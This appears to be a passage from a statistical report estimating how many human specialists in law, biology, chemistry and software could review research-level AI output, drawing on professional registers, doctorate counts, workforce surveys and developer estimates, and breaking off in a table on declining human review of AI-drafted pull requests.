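Anyone who represents inventors before the US Patent and Trademark Office must normally join a national register, which requires a separate examination and a scientific or technical background. The register has roughly 50,000 active names. Perhaps a quarter are patent agents, who are not lawyers, which leaves about 37,500 lawyers, or 2.7% of the US total. Because the law requires these specialists to register, the count is unusually complete for the work it covers. But lawyers who argue patent cases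 in court need not register, and they may know best which patents survive a challenge. The register also doesn't sort people by technical field, so it lists chemists who write drug patents alongside engineers who write computer chip patents.

The third route is to look for people who work on unsettled law. The United States has about 200 accredited law schools. If each has 45 full-time professors, the total is 9,000, or 0.7% of the number of active lawyers. Some of these professors teach practical skills or study legal history, and many have not advised a client for years. Regular appellate advocates, who argue cases in appeal courts, come from legal practice instead. The US Supreme Court hears about 60 cases a year, usually with two or three advocates in each, which makes 120 to 180 appearances. Government lawyers and a few private specialists make many of these, and there are probably about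 a hundred regulars at most. Other appeal courts have many more regulars, but they have no separate licence by which to identify them. Lawyers who try to keep their clients out of court, such as those who plan taxes or draft contracts, are also left out of this count.

The three groups overlap and reflect different standards, so they can't sensibly be added together. The number of professors and the Texas share suggest a range of 9,000 to 96,000 people, or 0.7% to 7% of American lawyers, but neither end is a measured count of research-level specialists.

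Figures from China show a similar narrowing within a single field. Guangzhou has just over 30,000 lawyers, according to *突破 3 万人 广州执业律师队伍迈上新台阶* (杨, 2026). More than 2,500 of them (8%) do cross-border work, 1,227 (4%) are on the province's list of cross-border specialists, and 61 (0.2%) are on a national justice ministry list of 1,000. Shenzhen has about as many lawyers, and 961 of them are on the provincial list. The length of such lists depends on how many places officials create as well as on how many lawyers are good enough, so a national list with 1,000 places would be the same length if China had twice as many able specialists.

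### Research-level work without publications

In the sciences, people who can judge new research have usually published some. Few practising lawyers publish, and much of their most original analysis is in confidential advice, so a publication database would miss nearly all of them. Publication is also weaker evidence that someone can judge research in American law than in most sciences, because students edit most of the country's law reviews and choose the articles.

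A better test is whether a lawyer can handle questions that statutes and past cases leave open. Suppose an AI system argues that a decades-old insurance clause covers a kind of loss that did not exist when the insurer wrote it. A research-level specialist could judge whether the argument would hold up against a capable opposing lawyer, and whether a court ruling that accepted it would affect many other contracts. A barrister who has never published might do this better than a professor who has published a lot on constitutional theory.

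Even the best specialists will disagree about some of these questions. Appeal judges often split, and a later court may reject an argument that most experts thought sound. Two careful lawyers can therefore give the same AI-written brief different marks. Having three lawyers mark each brief would make the marks more reliable, but would take three times as many hours from a small group. Judges settle such questions, but rules on outside work would probably stop most serving judges from helping an AI company, so retired judges are more realistic recruits.

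As in medicine, ordinary practitioners can judge more routine questions, such as whether a cited case exists or a notice gives a tenant enough time. Every American state has at least 1,500 active lawyers. It is harder to find people who can judge new questions of state law. Wyoming, for example, had 1,726 active lawyers in the ABA's 2024 survey. If between 0.7% and 7% of them are specialists, the state has between 12 and 121 specialists across all fields of law.

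## Doctorates awarded: numbers and growth by country and field

Mathematicians, biologists, chemists and programmers don't need a licence to work, so there is no register of them to count. The closest substitute is the record of research doctorates, which train people to make an original contribution to a field. The United States awarded 59,015 of them in 2025 and China awarded 112,900. These figures cover doctorates awarded in a single year, and the total number of researchers they imply is much less certain. For example, the number of researchers with American doctorates in mathematics could be anywhere from about 9,000 to 33,000, depending on which reasonable assumptions are made about their careers.

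### Totals for six countries

| Country | Latest | Ten years earlier | Twenty years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 112,900 (2025) | about 54,000 | about 28,000 |
| United States | 59,015 (2025) | 54,886 | 43,385 |
| India | about 25,000 to 40,000 | about 24,000 | about 18,000 |
| Germany | about 27,000 | about 28,000 | about 23,000 |
| United Kingdom | about 25,000 | about 25,000 | about 15,000 |
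| Japan | about 16,000 | about 16,000 | about 17,000 |

The latest figures for India, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan date from the early 2020s. India's range is wide because its yearly total fell sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The US numbers are the most reliable. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, sponsors a yearly census of new doctoral graduates, the Survey of Earned Doctorates. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities* gives totals for every year from 1958 to 2024. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Number of African American Doctorates Reaches an All-Time High* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 59,015 and reports a rise of 1,002 from the year before. That total is only 884 above the published 2024 figure of 58,131, so NCSES may have revised the 2024 figure. The US total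 grew by about 8% in the ten years to 2025 and 36% in the twenty years to 2025.

China's total doubled in ten years and quadrupled in twenty. The 2025 figure is from the annual education communiqué, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), which excludes Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan and military academies. The total had never passed 100,000 before 2025, according to IT之家's *2025 年我国毕业博士生首次突破 10 万人，今年上半年新招收博士后 1.3 万人* (2026), so it must have grown by at least 13% that year. China now awards about two-fifths of the six-country total, up from about a fifth twenty years ago.

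Doctorate counts can differ between sources even for one country. For the United States in 2014, the OECD's annual *Education at a Glance*, which uses data reported by governments, gives about 67,000, while the Survey of Earned Doctorates counted 53,986. The OECD figure is about a quarter higher, probably because it uses a looser definition of a research doctorate. A growth rate that starts from one series and ends with the other would be badly wrong.

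### Four fields in the United States

The Chinese communiqué gives no breakdown by field. For the United States, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate* gives one detailed enough to follow four fields over twenty years.

| Field | 2004 | 2014 | 2024 | Growth, 10 years | Growth, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 1,076 | 1,874 | 2,093 | 12% | 95% |
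| Biological and biomedical sciences | 6,185 | 8,868 | 9,700 | 9% | 57% |
| Chemistry | 1,986 | 2,673 | 3,031 | 13% | 53% |
| Computer and information sciences | 948 | 1,988 | 2,982 | 50% | 215% |

Most of the growth in mathematics, biology and chemistry doctorates came before 2014. Computing doctorates kept growing quickly, and in 2024 there were almost as many as in chemistry. But this count is a poor guide to how many people can judge software, because many expert programmers don't have a doctorate.

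NCSES changed its field categories in 2021, and the table relies on a conversion between the old categories and the new. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* uses only the new ones and lists 2,738 doctorates in chemistry and 2,595 in computing for 2024. These are 10% and 13% lower than the converted figures. The new list puts another 549 computing doctorates under interdisciplinary sciences, along with 220 in data mining and machine learning and 112 in data science. Including all of these would bring the computing total to 3,476, a third more than the number listed under computing alone.

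The change also affects the figures within mathematics. In the converted series, "Mathematics" falls from 635 in 2014 to 227 in 2024, while "other" mathematics and statistics rises from 356 to 913. Under the new categories, the 2024 figures are 921 people in mathematics, 442 in applied mathematics and 641 in statistics. The fall in "Mathematics" is almost certainly due to relabelling, so only the total for the whole group is safe to compare over time. About a third of that total are statisticians, most of whom could not judge a proof in algebra.

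### From a flow to a stock

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

stock = doctorates a year × years in a career × correction for past growth × share who stay in research

For mathematics and statistics in the United States, multiplying 2,093 doctorates a year by an assumed 30-year career after the doctorate gives 62,790 people, which is too high because universities awarded far fewer of these doctorates in the 1990s. NCSES gives a figure for every fifth year, so a better method is to estimate the total for each five-year period by averaging the figures at its two ends and multiplying by five.

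| Period | Doctorates at start and end | Estimated total for the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 1999 | 1,118 and 1,083 | 5,503 |
| 1999 to 2004 | 1,083 and 1,076 | 5,398 |
| 2004 to 2009 | 1,076 and 1,553 | 6,573 |
| 2009 to 2014 | 1,553 and 1,874 | 8,568 |
| 2014 to 2019 | 1,874 and 2,010 | 9,710 |
| 2019 to 2024 | 2,010 and 2,093 | 10,258 |

The periods add up to about 46,000 doctorates, so the correction for past growth is 0.73 (46,000 ÷ 62,790). NCSES has every year's total for all fields together, and the 30 years to 2024 add up to 1.46 million doctorates. Multiplying the 2024 total by 30 gives 1.74 million, so the correction is milder, at 0.84.

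When figures are available for only two years, a shortcut is to assume steady percentage growth between them. The average yearly number is then (new − old) ÷ ln(new ÷ old), where ln is the natural logarithm. For China from 2005 to 2025, that is (112,900 − 28,000) ÷ ln(112,900 ÷ 28,000), or about 60,900 doctorates a year and 1.2 million over twenty years. Multiplying the 2025 figure by twenty would give 2.3 million, nearly twice as many.

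The share who stay in research is much harder to estimate, though first jobs give some indication. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* reports that 33,765 of the 58,131 people who earned doctorates in 2024 had a definite job or research post in the United States. Of these, 13,296 were going to postdoctoral positions, which are temporary posts for further research training, and 8,098 to other academic jobs. Together, these 21,394 people made up 63% of those with definite US plans but only 37% of all graduates. Neither percentage measures the share who stay in research, because some academic jobs are all teaching, some company jobs are all research, and many postdocs leave research when their contract ends.

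People also keep leaving throughout their careers. If 60% of graduates start in research and 3% of those remaining leave each year, the average share still in research over 30 years is about 40%:

60% × (1 − 0.97³⁰) ÷ (30 × 0.03) ≈ 40%

The next table covers three staying shares and a longer career. For the longer career, figures for 1984 and 1989 from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field of doctorate and citizenship status* raise the total from 46,000 doctorates to about 55,000.

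| Share who stay in research | 30-year career | 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,200 | 11,000 |
| 40% | 18,400 | 22,000 |
| 60% | 27,600 | 33,000 |

Assuming careers last ten years longer raises the estimate by only a fifth, because the cohorts from the 1980s were small. Raising the staying share from 20% to 60% triples the estimate, and this input has the weakest evidence. Using a single staying share for the whole period also hides changes over time, which are large even in the figures for first jobs. Among new mathematics and statistics graduates going straight into US jobs other than postdocs, the share going to academia fell from 73% in 2004 to 39% in 2024, and the 2024 figure was 12 percentage points higher than in 2023.

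### Migration, joint degrees and uneven standards

The 18,400 people in the middle of that table hold US doctorates, but some live outside the United States. Temporary visa holders earned 51% of US doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 2024. Across science and engineering, 85% of the visa holders with definite plans were staying in the country. An estimate for the United States would have to subtract those who left and add the mathematicians who trained abroad and moved there.

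Migration does not distort a world total if every figure in it counts degrees. A student from Shanghai who earns a doctorate in Michigan and goes home is counted once, in the American figures. Adding American doctorates to a Chinese survey of working researchers would count her twice. It is tempting to mix the two kinds of data because few countries publish good figures for both.

Counts of degrees can include joint degrees twice. Under a *cotutelle*, universities in two countries supervise one student, and both countries may record the doctorate. France awarded 14,900 doctorates in 2025, 1% more than in 2024, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Les docteurs diplômés en 2025* (2026), while international *cotutelles* among its doctoral students rose by 12.9%. Double counting probably has only a small effect on world totals for now.

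Professional doctorates cause bigger differences between countries. NCSES excludes degrees that mainly prepare people to practise a profession, such as the American MD in medicine and JD in law. Its figures are therefore almost useless for counting legal experts. The United States has about 1.37 million active lawyers but awarded only 97 research doctorates in law and legal studies in 2024. In Germany, many medical students write a fairly short thesis during their studies and receive the title *Dr. med.*, which does count as a doctorate. Medicine accounts for perhaps a quarter of the German total, so on a stricter definition Germany's 27,000 doctorates might be closer to 20,000.

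Standards also vary between universities, and between supervisors in the same department. China's rapid expansion makes standards harder to assess from the totals alone. If the number of students has grown faster than the number of good supervisors, the average new graduate may be less well trained than before. But the expansion may instead have made room for able people whom universities used to turn away.

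### The years between a doctorate and mature judgement

A new graduate may know her thesis topic better than anyone, but learning to judge whether a result matters to the wider field takes longer, because it depends on having seen which past results led to further progress. Nobody has measured how long this takes, and it surely varies by person and field.

The total depends heavily on how long mature judgement is assumed to take. In the mathematics example, about 20,000 of the 46,000 doctorates date from the last ten years. If mature judgement takes ten years, only the other 26,000 count, and if 40% of those people stay in research, the total falls from 18,400 to 10,400. If it takes five years, the total is about 14,300. The 10,400 and 14,300 figures are a little too high, since people in the older cohorts have had more time to leave research.

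The delay matters even more for China. The steady-growth shortcut implies that well over half of the doctorates China awarded in the past twenty years came in the last ten. China's lead in new graduates is therefore much bigger than its lead, if it has one, in people with long research experience. That will change as the recent cohorts get older.

### The fall in new American students

Fewer Americans and foreigners started a US doctorate in 2025. NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026) reports that first-time, full-time doctoral enrolment in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9%, while total doctoral enrolment rose by 0.9%. The total still rose because students from earlier, larger intakes had not yet finished their degrees.

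New students on temporary visas fell by 16.2%, from 23,756 to 19,915, while new students who were citizens or permanent residents fell by 4.4%. *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026) reports these figures and links the decline to uncertainty over research funding and immigration policy. A university that takes on a doctoral student commits to five or six years of support, often from a professor's grants. By 10 April 2026, the National Institutes of Health had ended 1,392 grants with about $539 million unspent, though it later restored some of them. The Trump administration has also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 54.7% in 2027. Congress can reject the cut, and the foundation's 2026 budget fell by only 0.9%.

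The drop looks smaller over a longer period. The 2025 intake was 46,264, close to the 46,670 of 2021, because numbers had risen quickly in between. The intake fell more sharply in 2020, by about 11.5%, when the pandemic kept foreign students away, but it recovered within a year. A quick recovery looks less likely this time. A survey of 55 leading research universities, which 周 also cites, found that they admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

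Most students who started in 2025 will graduate in 2030 or 2031, so the doctorate totals will not reflect the fall in intake until then. If mature judgement takes another ten years, the fall will affect the number of experienced specialists from about 2040. One bad year would have little effect. If mathematics and statistics lost 9.9% of one cohort, or 207 of 2,093 people, a 40% staying share would mean 83 fewer researchers, less than 0.5% of the stock of 18,400. If every later intake were smaller by the same amount, the shortfall after ten years of smaller graduating classes would be about 830 people, or 4.5%. The stock would still grow, because cohorts of nearly 1,900 would replace the retiring 1990s cohorts of about 1,100.

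The share of graduates who stay in research can fall much sooner after cuts. A laboratory that loses a grant may let researchers go within months, and a postdoc who cannot find another post may leave research for good. The job market showed signs of weakening before the 2025 cuts. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new mathematics and statistics graduates with a definite job or postdoc fell by 6 percentage points. People who leave research can still judge work in their field for a while, and a few may welcome paid work checking AI systems.

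Growth in China could outweigh the American decline. Chinese universities admitted 201,600 doctoral students in 2025, nearly 1.8 times the number who graduated that year. If 80% of them finish, that intake will produce about 161,000 doctorates around 2030, 48,000 more than in 2025. The American intake in science, engineering and health fell by about 5,000.

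## Biology and chemistry: surveys of the research workforce

Surveys of people's current work give a better estimate of how many biologists and chemists do research than counts of doctorates, which show only how many people enter these fields. The most detailed survey covers the United States. Scaling it up to the whole world gives between 380,000 and 1.1 million doctorate holders doing research in biology, and about 120,000 to 500,000 in chemistry. The ranges are wide because it is unclear who should count as doing research, and because few other countries publish comparable figures by field.

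### Eleven million researchers in all fields

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, put the world's researchers at 7.8 million in 2013, according to CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work*. The number rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021), or about 3.3% a year. If growth continued at that rate, the total reached about 11 million in 2024:

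7.8 million × 1.033¹¹ ≈ 11.1 million

These figures are full-time equivalents, so the number of people is higher. The total is partly guesswork because research surveys are expensive and some countries rarely run them.

The official definition of a researcher is also much broader than "scientist". The World Bank's *Goal 9* lists improved software and operational methods among the things researchers may produce, and the OECD (2026) includes engineers who design or oversee research and development (R&D) in any sector. An engineer developing a quieter dishwasher therefore counts as a researcher, just as a cell biologist does, and neither needs a doctorate. The definition goes back to the first *Frascati Manual* of 1963, which made it possible to compare countries, as *How many people in the world do research and development?* (2023) explains.

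By this definition, researchers made up 1.1% of employment in the average OECD country in 2024, up from 0.8% in 2015. Adding technicians and support staff gives total R&D personnel, about 1.6% of employment. The two groups are easy to confuse, especially for China, where only 42% of R&D personnel are researchers, compared with an average of 68% across the OECD and EU. China had 6.354 million full-time equivalent R&D personnel in 2022, according to China Daily's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel*, so it had about 2.7 million researchers (6.354 million × 42%), roughly a quarter of the world total.

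None of these totals separates biologists or chemists from everyone else.

### What American doctorate holders do

NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025) does separate them. Every two years, NCSES asks a sample of people with US research doctorates in science, engineering or health about their jobs. In the 2023 round, respondents named the activity they spent the most hours on in a typical week. The table uses results from NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. Biology here means the survey's life sciences, excluding agriculture, food science and conservation.

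| Main work activity | Doctorates in biology | Doctorates in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 95,400 (46%) | 28,900 (42%) |
| Management, sales or administration | 46,550 (22%) | 16,500 (24%) |
| Teaching | 27,700 (13%) | 11,800 (17%) |
| Professional services | 21,400 (10%) | 3,300 (5%) |
| Computing, design and other work | 17,750 (8%) | 8,650 (13%) |
| All employed | 208,850 | 69,150 |

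Fewer than half of each group mainly do research. About 16% of the biologists and 19% of the chemists work in occupations that NCSES classes as outside science and engineering. Another 12% of the biologists and 2% of the chemists work in health occupations.

But many people in the management row are still close to research. The head of a drug company's chemistry department may spend most of the week on budgets and hiring but still decide every month which results to believe. The survey data don't distinguish her from a chemist who now sells laboratory equipment.

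Teaching causes a similar problem. Only 3,000 (18%) of the 16,250 university and college chemistry teachers with US doctorates mainly do research, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation*. In biology, 9,900 (30%) of 33,000 do. Some of the rest work at colleges where nobody does much research, but others run active laboratories and spend more hours on students than on research.

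A looser measure also counts people whose second-largest activity is research. Across all the sciences, it raises the number from 251,550 to 389,550, a factor of 1.55 (NCSES). If the same factor applied in both fields, about 148,000 biologists and 45,000 chemists would qualify.

The biology column includes 13,900 people in biochemistry and biophysics who mainly do research. Moving them to chemistry would increase the number of research chemists by 48% and reduce the number of research biologists by 15%. People also change field after graduating. Of the 46,200 chemistry doctorate holders in science occupations, 9,300 work as life scientists, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers working in science occupations*. Many of them probably design or test drugs and could still judge a paper on chemical synthesis, so the estimates below include them under chemistry.

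### Researchers missing from the survey

The survey excludes researchers in the US whose only doctorate is from another country. This gap is probably largest among postdocs. US institutions have very roughly 20,000 postdocs in biology and 4,000 in chemistry, and a large share of them came from abroad after finishing their doctorates.

Official job counts cover everyone employed in an occupation, including people without US doctorates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Biochemists and Biophysicists* gives 35,200 jobs in 2025, but the 2023 doctorate survey found only 17,100 people with US doctorates in that occupation. Foreign-trained researchers and people without a doctorate, who qualify for some junior posts, must account for part of the difference. The gap is wider for medical scientists, who study human disease and its treatment. The Bureau's *Medical Scientists* gives 165,300 jobs in 2024,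 compared with 46,600 people in the doctorate survey. Some of these scientists have a medical degree instead of a PhD.

The number of chemist jobs is a poor measure of how many chemists have research expertise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemists and Materials Scientists* gives 84,900 chemist jobs in 2025, but a bachelor's degree is usually enough for one. A third of the jobs are in chemical manufacturing and 11% are in testing laboratories, where much of the work is checking that a product or a water sample meets a known standard. The doctorate survey found 15,700 chemists who mainly did research, less than a fifth of the number of chemist jobs. The job count also leaves out university chemists, whom the Bureau classes as teachers.

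The job counts combine foreign-trained researchers with people who have no doctorate, so they cannot show how many foreign-trained researchers to add. The high estimates below add 25%, which is a guess.

### Scaling up to the world

One way to scale up from US figures to the world is to use the US share of all researchers, which was 16.7% in 2013 according to UNESCO figures reported by CONAHEC. The world therefore had about six times as many researchers as the United States. This method assumes that researchers in other countries are split between fields in the same proportions as in the United States, and that the same share of them have doctorates.

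The multiple based on doctorates is lower. The six countries compared earlier awarded roughly 272,000 doctorates in the most recent year of data for each. The United States awarded 59,015 of these, so the total is 4.6 times the US number. Ten years earlier, the multiple was 3.7. Today's researchers earned their doctorates over several decades, so 4 is a reasonable low value, although it makes little allowance for countries outside the six.

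The upper multiple should probably be higher for chemistry than for biology, because American scientists write a smaller share of the world's chemistry papers than of its biology papers. China and India are especially active in chemistry. If the United States had only 11% of the world's research chemists, the multiple would be 9.

| Step | Biology, low | Biology, high | Chemistry, low | Chemistry, high |
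|---|---|---|---|---|
| US doctorates, mainly in research | 95,400 | 95,400 | 28,900 | 28,900 |
| Research as second activity | not added | × 1.55 | not added | × 1.55 |
| Doctorates from abroad | not added | × 1.25 | not added | × 1.25 |
| US total | 95,400 | 185,000 | 28,900 | 56,000 |
| World multiple | × 4 | × 6 | × 4 | × 9 |
| World total | 382,000 | 1.1 million | 116,000 | 504,000 |

Biology and chemistry together have between 0.5 and 1.6 million people, or 4% to 15% of the 11 million full-time-equivalent researchers in official counts. These percentages are rough because they compare a headcount with full-time equivalents, but neither end of the range looks unreasonable, given how many official researchers are engineers.

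Author counts are a better check. Databases of scientific papers list very roughly 1 to 1.5 million authors with at least five papers in biology and biomedical research, and 500,000 to 800,000 in chemistry. These counts should exceed the number of working researchers, because they include people who have retired, died or left research after a few papers. If half of the authors are still active, biology has 500,000 to 750,000, near the middle of the range, and chemistry has 250,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the low estimate of 116,000 for chemistry is too low, probably because it multiplies the United States total by only 4 and so misses many chemists in Asia.

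### Company scientists and confidentiality

Chemists are more likely than biologists to work for a company. According to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by field of doctorate*, for-profit companies employ 37,000 of the 69,150 US chemistry doctorate holders (54%) and 72,150 of the 208,850 in biology (35%). Four-year universities and medical schools employ 29% of the chemists and 40% of the biologists. These shares cover everyone with a job, including people who do no research.

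The subfield can matter more than the field. NCSES's broader business category, which includes non-profit organisations and the self-employed, accounts for 63% of people with doctorates in organic chemistry and 60% in immunology, but only 27% in zoology. An AI developer looking for an immunologist to judge a new antibody would therefore face much the same problem as one looking for an organic chemist.

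Company scientists often know things that never appear in papers. A medicinal chemist may know that a promising family of molecules damages the liver, because her employer spent three years finding out. If an AI system proposes one of those molecules, she is an ideal judge, but her contract probably forbids her to explain what is wrong with it, and even saying that it won't work could reveal confidential information. She may also need permission to do any outside work, and her employer has little reason to help an AI company that sells to its competitors.

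The type of research adds to the difficulty. Among those who mainly do research, a third of the chemists work on experimental development (new or improved products and processes), compared with 15% of the biologists. Companies have more reason to keep this work secret than basic research, because it is closer to the market.

If no company scientists were available and companies employed the same share of scientists worldwide as in the US, the range would fall from 116,000–504,000 to about 54,000–234,000 in chemistry, and from 382,000–1.1 million to about 250,000–730,000 in biology. These estimates are too pessimistic, since some employers allow consulting and much of what chemists know is in textbooks. The roughly 10,950 retired people with chemistry doctorates and 25,900 with biology doctorates in the United States could also help, though a duty of confidentiality can continue after someone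 leaves a job.

Counts of doctorate holders may also miss a good deal of company expertise. Across all fields, for-profit companies employ 144,650 of the 355,450 US doctorate holders who mainly do research (41%), according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*. Yet business accounted for 73% of R&D spending across OECD countries in 2024 (OECD, 2026). Expensive equipment and trials explain part of the gap, but companies also rely heavily on experienced researchers without doctorates.

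### When judging means repeating the experiment

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but reading is often not enough to check results from a wet laboratory, where people work with chemicals, cells or tissue. Suppose an AI system designs a protein and a laboratory reports that it kills a type of cancer cell. A specialist can tell from the report whether the experiment had a proper comparison group and whether the dose makes sense, but somebody has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the cells were contaminated or mislabeled.

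Repeating an experiment can take far more hours of work than reading about it. If a careful review takes 5 hours and repeating the experiment takes two people three months, the repeat takes 900 hours (2 × 450, with a working year of 1,800 hours), or 180 times as many. The laboratory also needs the right cells, equipment and safety approvals. A specialist without access to them may suspect that a result is wrong but be unable to prove it.

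The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which started in 2013, ran into these limits. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but by the time they finished in 2021, they had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. There were plenty of cancer biologists, but missing details in the original papers, materials that the organisers could not obtain and rising costs held the project back.

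Chemistry is sometimes easier to check. A chemist can often repeat a short synthesis in a few days and confirm the product with standard instruments, though a synthesis with thirty steps may take months. At the journal *Organic Syntheses*, an editor's laboratory repeats every procedure before publication.

Specialists can reject some AI results without entering a laboratory, such as a badly designed experiment or a molecule that would fall apart in water. When an experiment does need repeating, technicians and junior researchers can do most of the work, so the specialist may need only a few days for planning and interpretation. The number of results that can be checked in a year after passing a first reading therefore depends on laboratory space, staff and money as well as the number of specialists.

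## Software: developer estimates and the engineers who review expert code

Software has no licence register or useful count of doctorates, so estimates of the number of developers rely on surveys, job statistics and online accounts. They range from 19.6 million professionals to 180 million accounts. Far fewer people can judge expert code, meaning code whose mistakes an ordinary working programmer would probably miss. Nobody counts these people, but a reasonable range is 34,000 to 800,000.

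### Why the totals differ ninefold

| Source | Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 180 million | 2025 | Accounts on a site for storing and sharing code |
| SlashData | 48.4 million | Third quarter of 2025 | People involved in software projects in any capacity |
| SlashData, professionals only | 36.5 million | Early 2025 | The same, without amateurs |
| JetBrains | 19.6 million | 2024 | Professional developers |

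The number of GitHub accounts is a poor measure of the number of developers. One programmer may have separate accounts for work and hobbies, companies create accounts for automated tools, and some people sign up to report a single bug and never return. About 36 million accounts, a fifth of the total, were new in 2025, according to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026*. If each of the 48.4 million developers in SlashData's estimate had exactly one GitHub account, 131.6 million of the 180 million accounts (73%) would not belong to any of them.

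SlashData, a market research firm, had run 29 surveys by 2025, each of more than 10,000 developers. A survey can show what share of developers live in South Asia or use Python, but not how many developers exist. To estimate the total, the firm combines its survey results with employment statistics from the United States and the European Union and with the number of accounts on GitHub and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 48.4 million figure in SlashData's *Global Developer Population* is therefore not fully independent of GitHub's own figure.

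The firm's definition is also broad. Nearly 9 million of the 47.2 million developers it counted in early 2025 used visual tools that let people build software with little or no code, according to SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025). About 10.7 million of all the developers counted were amateurs.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools, starts from national labour statistics. It divides the number of developers in a country by the country's population, projects that density forward, and multiplies it by the latest population figure. For a country without data, it uses a density near the bottom of the region's range (the 10% quantile). If ten neighbouring countries had 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 developers per 1,000 people, a country of 50 million without data would get about 2 per 1,000, or 100,000 developers. Using the regional average of 5.5 would give 275,000.

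SlashData counts 16.9 million more professionals than JetBrains' *Data Playground*. The difference in dates explains little of this gap, since another year of growth at JetBrains' latest rate of 7.7% would add only 1.5 million. The average error of JetBrains' model, 14% or 2.7 million, is also far too small to explain it. Freelancers can't be the main reason either, because SlashData counts 22 million professionals at companies with more than 50 employees, which is more than JetBrains' whole total.

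The estimates probably differ mainly because they define developers differently. Labour statistics usually record one main occupation per person, so a biologist who writes data-analysis software every day counts as a biologist, while SlashData might count her as a professional developer. JetBrains' figure is the better starting point for counting expert reviewers because it mostly covers people whose main job is software, though its list of relevant US occupations includes statisticians and software testers.

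### From working developers to expert reviewers

Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else can read before it is added. This reading is called code review, and it is an ordinary part of the job. In JetBrains' figures for India, 1.58 million of 2.57 million developers review code. Only 407,000 developers there have 11 or more years of experience, so at least 74% of the reviewers have less.

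Experience is one way to narrow the total. JetBrains estimates that 7.1 million professional developers worldwide are 35 or over. Age seems a fair proxy for a decade of experience, at least in India, where 381,000 developers are 35 or over. But a developer who has maintained the same payroll system for ten years may never have had to judge an unfamiliar design, so 7.1 million is far too high for research-level work.

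Job grades are closer to a judgement of ability, because an employer has decided who deserves them. Many software companies have a career ladder for engineers who don't become managers, with staff and principal engineers at the top. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) groups 386 developers at one software company by grade, including 55 staff engineers and 16 principal engineers. If the same shares applied to all 19.6 million professionals, there would be 3.6 million people in the two grades (71 ÷ 386 × 19.6 million), of whom about 812,000 would be principal engineers. The principal engineer figure depends on 16 people at one firm. Grades also differ between companies, and some principal engineers are experts only in their employer's systems.

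Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, offer more visible evidence because their maintainers judge strangers' code in public when deciding which changes to accept. No worldwide count of these maintainers exists. Anthropic, which has concentrated on important software, reported security flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Assuming five active maintainers per project, those projects would have 3,400 maintainers, and if 10,000 projects are important enough to count, the total would be 50,000. Five is a guess, and many widely used projects depend on one or two people.

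Most expert engineers work on private code, so these figures don't include them. If nine equally able engineers work on private code for every maintainer, the total is 34,000 to 500,000.

Some specialties are small enough to estimate separately. Very roughly 2,000 people are listed as maintainers of parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. LLVM and GCC, the main open-source compilers for C and C++, probably have several hundred regular contributors each. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so one mistake in it can break many other programs. The main international association of cryptography researchers has a few thousand members, but many of them work on the mathematics and might not notice a flaw in the code that implements it.

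| Route | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals aged 35 or over | 7.1 million | Measures experience, not skill |
| Staff and principal engineers | 3.6 million | Grades from one company |
| Principal engineers only | 812,000 | Share rests on 16 people |
| Major maintainers and their equals in private companies | 34,000 to 500,000 | Three guessed inputs |
| Linux kernel maintainers | about 2,000 | One specialty |

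The range of 34,000 to 800,000 uses the low estimate for maintainers and their equals as its bottom and the estimate for principal engineers as its top. The number who could judge research-level work, such as a new way to keep a database correct after a crash, seems more likely to be in the lower half, because companies usually promote engineers to principal for leadership and knowledge of the company as well as technical skill.

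### How review changed as AI wrote more code

AI agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Developers merged (accepted) 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 217 million hours, or a year's work for about 120,000 people working 1,800 hours each. That is 0.6% of JetBrains' estimate of professional developers, so there are enough programmers to look at every pull request briefly. Ten minutes is enough to review a corrected typo, but an expert might need days to review a change to a kernel's memory management.

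He and his colleagues studied one company's attempt to increase output quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company suited the experiment well because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Other changes happened at the same time, so he and his colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09.

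The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
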